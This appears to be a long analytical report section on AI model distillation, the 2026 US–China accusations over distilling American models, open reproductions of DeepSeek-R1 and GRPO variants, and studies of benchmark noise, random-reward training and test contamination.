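These results look much better than those of early attempts to copy ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. People rated the models' output as competitive with ChatGPT's. But in automatic tests, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data didn't cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy. The paper concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitation.

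DeepSeek had several advantages over those projects. Its base models were stronger, its students trained on more than 25 times as many tokens, and R1's answers included step-by-step reasoning rather than only a polished reply. Even so, the 2023 warning partly holds. The students did best in mathematics, where examples are plentiful and easy to check, and a high score there is weak evidence of ability in subjects the examples left out.

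### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold, but describes its evidence as patchy. The calculation for models distilled from R1 compares them with ordinary models that reach the same scores. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA Diamond and at least a hundredfold on MATH. Such a large difference suggests that the MATH figure reflects how well the training examples matched the test, and that it is not a good guide to the savings in general.

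Two other comparisons cover a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3's sixfold reduction in training tokens is an upper limit on distillation's contribution, because Ai2 also improved other parts of the process. OpenAI's "mini" models are distilled from its larger ones and probably have several times fewer parameters. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5 mini's only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do clearly worse on some tests, especially tests of factual recall.

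One of these comparisons is in tokens and the other is in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. Both are consistent in direction with the GPQA result, so "several-fold" is a reasonable guess, but it is too rough for a developer to plan a budget with.

Copying reasoning skills across many kinds of task is also harder than copying answers to mathematics questions. Epoch AI, following Lambert, thinks that copying these broader skills usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer with a strong model to copy from must still build the training tasks and pay for its own model's attempts at them.

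### When a student can beat its teacher

A student model that only imitates its teacher tends to end up somewhat weaker, but a developer can add information that the teacher's answers lack, most clearly by using an automatic checker. Suppose the teacher solves a type of problem 60% of the time. The developer collects ten answers to each problem, and the checker accepts about six. The student then trains only on correct solutions, and if it learns the general approach from them, it may solve new problems of this type more than 60% of the time.

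This works only on problems that the teacher sometimes solves, because if all ten answers are wrong, the student has nothing to learn from. A problem that the teacher solves nine times in ten also leaves nine times as many examples as one it solves once in ten, so a careless developer ends up training the student mostly on easy problems. A checker that looks only at the final answer will also accept bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. And no checker for essays or business advice is as dependable as those for mathematics.

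A student can also learn from several teachers and combine their strengths, or continue with reinforcement learning after distillation. Once it learns from its own attempts, the teacher's ability no longer limits it, and distillation has served as a cheap starting point for further progress.

A student model can beat its teacher without advancing the frontier, because the teacher may no longer be the best model by the time the student appears. The company that owns the teacher can also run the same kind of checker on its own model's answers months before outsiders get access. An open developer has a better chance of advancing the frontier in a narrow field where it has a checker that the closed company lacks. For example, a group of chemists with many unpublished lab results could reject wrong predictions that OpenAI couldn't spot.

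### The 2026 dispute over copying

American companies and officials spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese open-weight companies of distilling closed American models without permission. Just Security reports that in February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek had systematically collected answers from OpenAI's models. Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By July, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had also accused Alibaba and Z.ai.

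The White House joined the accusations against China in April. Its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, also predicted that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The argument grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Hours later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether the company had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). On 30 September, OpenAI itself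 accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on 8 September. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported.

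In July, China's commerce ministry rejected accusations that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but defended distillation as a practice widespread in both countries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Beijing then accused American companies of distilling Chinese models, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

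After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if the US punished Chinese companies over it (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

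American companies do use open models' outputs to train their own models. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, fine-tuned its Inkling model on answers from Kimi K2.5. Florian Brand, a research engineer at Prime Intellect, told MarketWatch that worries about distillation were largely overblown because it is only a small part of training.

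Lambert has suggested that an exchange might contain about 10,000 tokens. At that length, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would come to 160 billion tokens, 40 times what DeepSeek used for R1's student models. That would be plenty to improve a model's later training but still small beside the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, as Brand's point implies. The US agencies spoke of billions of tokens, so the exchanges may have been much shorter than Lambert assumed.

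But the number of tokens can't show whether distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. The 4 billion tokens in DeepSeek's own experiment made a large difference to its student models. Judging the agencies' claim requires knowing how much weaker the Chinese models would have been without answers from American models, and neither side has published that comparison. Both sides also have a lot to gain from their version, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and those companies could lose access to American customers.

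### Copying or independent work with less compute

A steady lag could come from copying or simply from having less compute than the leader. Developers who copy have to wait for the leader to release a model before they can collect its answers and train on them, so they match it a few months later. Those with less compute could follow the same pattern without copying anything.

In a simple model, the leader's effective compute (raw compute adjusted for improvements in method) grows by a factor of G each year. A follower with equally good methods but 1/k of the compute reaches the leader's present level after log k / log G years. If the follower has a tenth of the compute and effective compute grows tenfold a year, it stays one year behind.

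Now suppose that distillation makes the follower's compute three times as effective. Its compute disadvantage shrinks from a factor of 10 to about 3.3, and its lag falls to log 3.3 / log 10 years, or roughly six months. The lag is as steady as before. A follower that copies nothing but has 30% of the leader's compute will also be about six months behind. A steady lag is therefore no evidence for or against distillation. The length of the lag could be evidence, but only if outsiders knew each company's compute and how fast methods were improving, and they know neither very well.

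Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If these estimates are right, Moonshot needed about an eleventh of the compute. Better methods known to everyone, Moonshot's own inventions and distillation could each explain part of that difference, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

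Epoch AI leans towards compute as the explanation for the steady lag, guessing that the gap in overall computing budgets hasn't changed much. But the gap in compute for individual training runs has grown somewhat. If the gap in overall budgets has grown too, something else must be helping the open-weight companies more than it used to. That could be distillation or better research.

The history of reasoning models suggests that copying doesn't fully explain how open models keep up with the frontier. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its first such models and showed users only summaries, so competitors couldn't simply train on it. Several companies still built reasoning models within months. Knowing from OpenAI that the approach worked helped them, but they had to do much of the training themselves.

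Some researchers look for signs of distillation by identifying words and phrases that each model uses unusually often and grouping models with similar phrasing. On this evidence, DeepSeek may have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. AI-written text is now common on the web, so a model can pick up another's phrasing from ordinary pretraining data even if its developer never queried the other model.

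A controlled experiment would be much more informative. A developer could train the same base model twice with equal compute, once with closed models' answers in the data and once without, and test both versions on private benchmarks. The accused companies could run this experiment most easily, and may already have done so during their research. A group such as Ai2 could run it publicly at a smaller scale, because it can identify which parts of its training data came from other models.

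Restricted releases offer another test. If open models depend heavily on copying, they should take longer to match abilities that closed companies have kept to themselves than abilities anyone can buy. Anthropic at first gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in April 2026. By October Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had reached 160, and Anthropic was warning that it rivalled Mythos at hacking, as Ruberry noted. This does not show that Z.ai made the progress independently, because it could have copied from GPT-5.5, which scored 162 and had been on general sale since April.

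If American companies managed to cut off their competitors' access, a follower that had relied on a threefold saving from distillation would drift from six months behind to twelve, according to a rough estimate from the simple model. Kratsios predicted something similar in April. So far, Moonshot's lag at release has shrunk, from 95 days for Kimi K3 in July to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Outsiders don't know how much access Moonshot had lost by then, if any, so they can't infer from the shorter lag whether it had ever depended on distillation.

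## What the reproductions of DeepSeek-R1 copied and what they added

Outsiders can't tell how much Moonshot or Z.ai copied, but other developers' attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 are much better documented. Most of those teams named their starting models, and many released their data and code. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares eight public sets of worked solutions for fine-tuning and 15 models that other teams trained with reinforcement learning.

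### What DeepSeek published and what it withheld

OpenAI had shown the ability first, in September 2024, when it announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME mathematics competition, while the older GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI said it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning and that o1's scores rose with both more training and more thinking time, but it did not publish the algorithm.

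DeepSeek released R1 four months later. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test, against 79.2% for the December version of o1, so it was not a capability advance. But DeepSeek explained the method publicly, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) was the first open research to show that reinforcement learning alone could teach a language model to reason this way.

DeepSeek trained a companion model, R1-Zero, by giving the base model of DeepSeek-V3 problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct answers in the right format, without providing worked solutions. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The word "wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders, was nearly absent early in training and became common after about 8,000 steps. But R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so for R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned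 the model on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning.

DeepSeek released the weights of both models and of six smaller models distilled from R1, along with the training formula and the reward rules. It also described its failed attempts to reward each reasoning step separately and to search through possible solutions as AlphaGo searches through moves. It withheld the training data and many of the settings, so others could run R1 but could not repeat its training exactly.

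Some of the missing details appeared later in 2025, when Nature published an expanded version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a supplement on training. It describes 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming questions and several other sets. It reports that training R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier experiments on a smaller model and the far larger cost of training DeepSeek-V3.

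### Fine-tuning on R1's reasoning

The easier way to reproduce R1 was to distill it by fine-tuning an existing model on R1's written reasoning. The table shows the results Zhang and colleagues collected for models with 32 billion parameters, with DeepSeek's own distilled model for comparison. All the models started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Dataset | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
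| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% | 96.2% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0% | 90.6% |
| Light-R1 | 79,000 | 73.0% | – |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% | 94.4% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |

Training on 817 examples worked as well on MATH as training on DeepSeek's 800,000, but it left the model about 15 points lower on the harder AIME, a difference of between four and five of its 30 problems. Light-R1 closed that gap with a tenth of DeepSeek's data by starting with a million problems and keeping those that a small reasoning model usually failed. AM had nearly 18 times as many examples as Light-R1 and scored no higher on AIME. The projects differ in other ways, but together they suggest that adding carefully chosen examples stops helping much after some tens of thousands.

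The smallest datasets took more work to build than their size suggests. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) selected 1,000 questions for difficulty, diversity and quality. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), *s1* started with 59,000 questions and discarded any that either of two Qwen models could already solve, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the answers. Fine-tuning then took only about seven GPU-hours and cost a few tens of dollars. *LIMO* screened tens of millions of problems to find its 817.

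*LIMO* (2025) hypothesizes that a model already has the knowledge it needs from pretraining, so a few good demonstrations can teach it to use that knowledge. The results fit this hypothesis, but the choice of starting model could also explain them. Most of these teams began with Qwen2.5-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, while DeepSeek and AM began with the less capable base model. Model size also mattered. A 7-billion-parameter model scored only 30% on AIME even after training on Synthetic-1, a dataset of 894,000 examples.

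Muennighoff and colleagues also added their own technique, budget forcing, which controls how long the model reasons. When the model tries to stop, the program can append the word "Wait", which makes it continue and sometimes correct itself. The program can also cut the reasoning short. Extending the reasoning raised the AIME score from 50% to 57%. Budget forcing is a small advance in method, though OpenAI had already shown that longer reasoning helps.

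The best-documented copy is Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025). By May 2025, *Open R1* had published 350,000 checked examples of R1's reasoning and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model. In Hugging Face's tests, this model scored 52.7% on AIME, while the model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output scored 51.3%. Hugging Face's model did slightly better on programming and worse on MATH. Such small differences mean little, because DeepSeek had reported an AIME score of 55.5% for its model, 4.2 points higher than Hugging Face measured.

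Differences in testing can even reverse a result. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported that the OpenThoughts model beat DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student on MATH. But in the table, which combines scores from different teams, the OpenThoughts model is almost four points behind. Some of the public training sets also contained MATH questions, so AIME is the better guide.

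One of Hugging Face's models did outscore R1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The team had trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 100,000 of R1's solutions to programming problems. But OpenAI had already entered a specialized version of o1 in the 2024 Olympiad, under the same conditions as the human competitors, and it placed in the 49th percentile. Outscoring R1 therefore doesn't show that Hugging Face had passed the frontier.

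All eight public datasets in the survey contain reasoning from R1, though LIMO also drew on other models and human experts. The first version of s1's dataset used Google's Gemini, so a team needed a strong model to generate the reasoning, but not necessarily R1. Closed models also did some of the routine checking. For Bespoke-Stratos, a small OpenAI model checked whether R1's mathematics answers were correct. It accepted 73% of them, while a simple rule-based check had accepted only 25%.

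### GRPO, R1's training algorithm

Repeating DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was harder. DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in 2024. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model called a critic to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. The critic is usually as large as the main model, so it uses a lot of memory and compute. GRPO replaces the critic by comparing several answers to the same question.

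The model first writes a group of G answers. A checker gives each one a reward r, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the first answer more probable and the other three less probable, by adjusting the model's parameters to increase

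J = (1/G) Σ [min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_i]

Here ρ_i is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it, so it starts at 1. The clip function limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. If ε is 0.2, the correct answer contributes 1.73 to the sum at first and 2.08 once its probability has risen by 20%, and raising the probability further adds nothing. D_i estimates how far the model has moved from an earlier reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

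If the four answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them about how to solve the question.

DeepSeek's own tests suggest that GRPO's main benefit over PPO is convenience. On MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings. Careful tuning brought it close, but it still needed extra memory for the critic.

### Repeating the reinforcement learning

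Four early projects show how much the attempts differed.

| Project | Builder | Starting model | Problems | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| TinyZero | UC Berkeley | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | – | PPO |
| SimpleRL | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 8,000 | PPO |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | StepFun | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 129,000 | PPO |
| DeepScaleR | Agentica | DeepSeek's student, 1.5 billion | 40,000 | GRPO |

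TinyZero cost less than $30 and produced a model that learned to check and correct its own work on arithmetic and logic puzzles, a small part of what R1 could do. A group at Fudan University reduced the essential code for GRPO to 300 lines. Projects like these confirmed DeepSeek's basic account and let students watch the method work on cheap hardware.

The reproductions also showed that some parts of DeepSeek's recipe were optional. Three of the four used PPO instead of GRPO, and Open-Reasoner-Zero dropped the formatting reward and rewarded only correct answers. DeepSeek had not published tests of all these variations, and anyone planning an expensive training run would want to know which ones matter.

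DeepScaleR combined both kinds of reproduction. It started from a model that had already learned from R1, then used reinforcement learning to raise its AIME score from 28.9% to 43.1%. Ji and colleagues say this is better than o1-preview, OpenAI's first release of o1, but OpenAI had reported a score of 44.6% for it. The result was still impressive for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Ji and colleagues trained the same student model and reached 42.3%. They got the best results with problems the model solved some of the time, and worse results with a set so hard that the model initially earned only 17% of the possible reward. This is partly because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail.

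None of these small models came close to R1, and DeepSeek's own results had given reason to expect this. DeepSeek had trained Qwen's 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, generating 512 answers a step, or over five million in total. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, while a model of the same size trained to imitate R1 scored 72.6%. For a group with a small budget, training a model to imitate R1 was cheaper and more effective than repeating R1's training.

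These projects also depended on Alibaba's Qwen models almost as heavily as the fine-tuned models did. Of the 15 models in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, all but Xiaomi's MiMo started from a Qwen model or a descendant of one. Four of the 15 were trained on R1's reasoning before reinforcement learning.

### Two corrections to GRPO

In March 2025, two teams published improvements to GRPO. One team, from two Singapore universities and Sea AI Lab, part of the Singapore technology company Sea, found two biases in the usual version and proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", to correct them.

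One bias arises because training programs normally apply GRPO to each token and then average over the answer, which spreads a long answer's advantage over more tokens. In the example above, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.58, but each token of the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty. The model therefore has less reason to avoid long wrong answers than short ones. This bias may explain some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, which DeepSeek had presented as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer.

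The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If one answer in 16 is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the division multiplies the differences between rewards by about four. If eight are correct, it multiplies them by two. Questions that are very hard or very easy for the model therefore count for more than GRPO's designers probably intended.

Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. The advantage becomes the reward minus the group's average, which is 0.75 for the correct answer in the example and −0.25 for each wrong one. With this change, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME, which Ji and colleagues call a record for open reproductions of R1-Zero.

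The second improvement, DAPO, came from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It raises GRPO's upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. With ε at 0.2 for both limits, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one update, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. Unlikely tokens therefore gain probability slowly, and the model's answers become too alike. Over ten updates at the limit, DAPO would make an unlikely token about 12 times as probable, rather than six times.

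DAPO also discards questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps drawing new ones until the batch contains only questions with mixed results. The model has to write more answers, but it learns from every question in the batch. To deal with the length bias, DAPO gives every token in the batch equal weight and penalizes answers that run far too long.

ByteDance tested DAPO on the same Qwen base model that DeepSeek had used. Ordinary GRPO reached only 30% on AIME, compared with DeepSeek's 47%, while DAPO reached 50%. The published formula was evidently not enough to repeat DeepSeek's result, and the details DeepSeek withheld probably mattered a lot. ByteDance worked out its own substitutes and published them with its code and 17,000 training problems.

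### What was recovered and what was new

Most of this work reproduced what DeepSeek already had. The teams rebuilt a working recipe, assembled public data to replace the private data, and showed that small models could be trained to reason for tens of dollars. This report counts that as diffusion, and it happened quickly. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Huan Sun as saying that R1 may have influenced almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models.

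The corrections to GRPO are method advances. The finding that a strong model can learn to reason at length from about a thousand good examples is a more modest one. None of the reproductions produced a capability advance. The best scores in the table are still below what o1 achieved in 2024.

The open community did not develop all the new methods on its own. DAPO came from a very large company, and Dr. GRPO came partly from a corporate laboratory. Seven of the 16 reinforcement learning datasets in the survey came from Tencent, ByteDance, Microsoft, StepFun or Skywork. Companies also used public data. StepFun, for example, took more than half of Open-Reasoner-Zero's problems from Hugging Face's public collection. Companies were better able to pay for long training runs, while small groups supplied data, tools and cheap tests.

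Some developers adopted the fixes for later models. The French company Mistral raised the upper clipping limit for its Magistral reasoning model in 2025 and dropped groups whose answers all earned the same reward. Ai2 did both for Olmo 3 and also stopped dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish enough about their training to show whether they use these changes or had found them earlier.

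Each correction probably made less difference than its adoption suggests. Two teams noticed the length bias and published within weeks of each other, so either would have exposed it without the other. The fixes mainly saved other developers the time it would have taken to find them.

The community now has an open recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on some kinds of model, but not all. Ai2 published one for Olmo 3, which uses all 32 billion of its parameters for every token. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning took about two thirds as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero and R1.

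R1 itself is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Such models are harder to train with reinforcement learning because the software that generates the answers and the software that updates the model can select different parameters for the same token, which makes the probability ratio ρ unreliable. In May 2026, Lambert still saw no fully open recipe for these models. He named Thinking Machines' Tinker and Prime Intellect's Lab as tools that support open work but are partly closed, and he wasn't sure they were open enough to sustain an open ecosystem.

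Hugging Face had set out to fill this gap in three steps, first reproducing the models distilled from R1, then repeating the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally taking a base model through the whole training process. In May 2026, a year after Hugging Face finished the first step, the project's page still didn't list the other two as complete.

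## Whether the reproductions created new reasoning ability

Most of the scores in the last section came from the teams that trained the models. Each team chose its own test settings, and many relied on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. One extra correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points, so a few lucky answers can look like the effect of a better training method. Checking which gains were real should come before asking whether any of them reflect new skills.

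### How much scores vary by chance

A language model picks each token partly at random, and a starting number called the seed fixes those picks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed. On AIME 2024, the same model's score varied by up to 15 points. Moving a model to a different computer cluster also changed its score by up to 8 points, and a 7-billion-parameter version of s1 scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another.

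The team recommends averaging at least ten runs on a test this small. DeepSeek had averaged 64 runs, but the published AIME scores for *LIMO* and Oat-Zero, the Dr. GRPO team's model, each came from a single run.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under the same conditions, with ten runs for each year's AIME. The table gives some of the averages. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and the Instruct models are Alibaba's own instruction-following versions.

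| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek's 1.5B student | – | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B base | – | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Oat-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct | By Alibaba | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% |
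| Qwen2.5 7B base | – | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | By Alibaba | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |
| s1.1 | Fine-tuning | 19.0% | 21.0% | 80.8% |
| OpenThinker | Fine-tuning | 30.5% | 26.0% | 88.3% |

Reinforcement learning did little to improve models that had already learned from R1. Open-RS's reported gains were large on several tests, but in the retest none could be distinguished from chance. Of ten such models, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests. It gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024, compared with the 14.2 originally reported. That is still a solid result, since the random seed alone would typically make two ten-run averages differ by only two or three points.

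Base models gained more from reinforcement learning, especially on the easier MATH-500, though usually less than they gained from Alibaba's own training. Some of the AIME gains disappeared on newer questions. Oat-Zero beat its base model by more than seven points on the 2024 test but by only a tenth of a point on the 2025 test. Its average of 28.0% on the 2024 test was far below the record 43.3% from its single published run.

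Open-Reasoner-Zero was the exception. It beat Alibaba's Instruct model on five of the six tests in the study, and it kept its lead on the 2025 questions.

Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning gave steadier gains, and these mostly carried over to AIME 2025. Hugging Face's Open R1 model averaged 48.3% on AIME 2024, reasonably close to the 52.7% Hugging Face had reported. Fine-tuned models could still overfit, however. OpenThinker2, a later version of OpenThinker, improved greatly on AIME but fell to 81.6% on MATH-500.

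### Learning from random rewards

A real gain on a test can still come from something other than better reasoning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but rewarded answers by coin toss instead of checking whether they were correct. After 300 steps, the model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

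Training with random or incorrect rewards could improve Qwen models, but it rarely helped other model families. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. This is a problem for the R1 reproductions, because nearly all of them started from Qwen. A team that tested a new reward only on Qwen could easily have credited that reward with an improvement that random rewards would also have produced.

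Part of the improvement came from a change of style. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while working on a problem, even though it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it. After training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have lifted the overall score from about 49% to 58%. That increase is less than half of the gain from random rewards.

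Poor measurement of the starting model probably explains some of the rest. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, against Alibaba's published scores and those from the reproducibility study, which Prabhu also worked on. Most of the papers understated how good their models were before training. Some trained models scored below the correct figure for the model they started from.

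Shao and colleagues started from a score of 49.4% on MATH-500, while the reproducibility study measured 64.3% for the same base model. Measured from the higher score, the gain shrinks to about 6.5 points with random rewards and about 14 with correct rewards. These figures are rough because the two teams used different prompts and settings, but they suggest that much of the training taught the model to answer in the expected format.

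### Test questions in the training data

Qwen also seems to have seen many of the test questions before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced the missing text for any problem.

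The same test on AIME may help explain why Oat-Zero's gain vanished on newer questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 problems exactly and none of the 2025 problems.

Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which Qwen couldn't have memorized, and repeated the training on those. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made the training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They concluded that random rewards had mostly helped Qwen recall memorized answers.

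*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found support for this inside the model. It traced the recall to a few middle layers, where strengthening or weakening particular neurons made the model rely more or less on memorized answers. Llama showed no such pattern.

But memory doesn't explain everything. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied random rewards to OLMo 2 models saved at different points in their training, then tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems the models couldn't have memorized. Early versions gained almost nothing. Once OLMo 2 had begun its later training on selected, higher-quality data, some runs improved greatly, in one case from 13.5% to 80%, though the average gain in that experiment was only 4.5 points.

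Researchers have proposed other explanations for why rewards that carry no information can help. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* points to the clipping in GRPO. Random rewards push the model in opposite directions that should cancel out, but clipping cuts off some of these pushes. This biases the model towards what it already tended to do, which for Qwen includes writing code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this bias does not cause the gains. It proposes that stronger models write fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

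Mao and colleagues tested that argument by training two versions of OLMo 2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version still gained more. They think the later version already had useful abilities it wasn't using, and that almost any training on mathematics prompts could bring them out. When they replaced the whole prompt, including the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, with random tokens, the large gains disappeared.

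*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, still treated the question as open. The explanations are compatible, and each may be right for some models and tests. Under each explanation, random rewards bring out something already in the model. That raises the question of whether correct rewards do more.

### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

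Researchers usually approach this question with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model writes n answers and c of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones.

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 4 of 100 attempts, so its pass@1 is 4%. If 64 of those attempts are drawn at random, the chance that all of them are wrong is (36 × 35 × 34 × 33) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97), or about 1.5%, so its pass@64 is about 98.5%. The model can clearly find the solution, even though it almost always fails by the usual measure, pass@1.

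Suppose there are two such problems, and reinforcement learning raises the model's success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 4% to 45%, while average pass@64 falls from 98.5% to about 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

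| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
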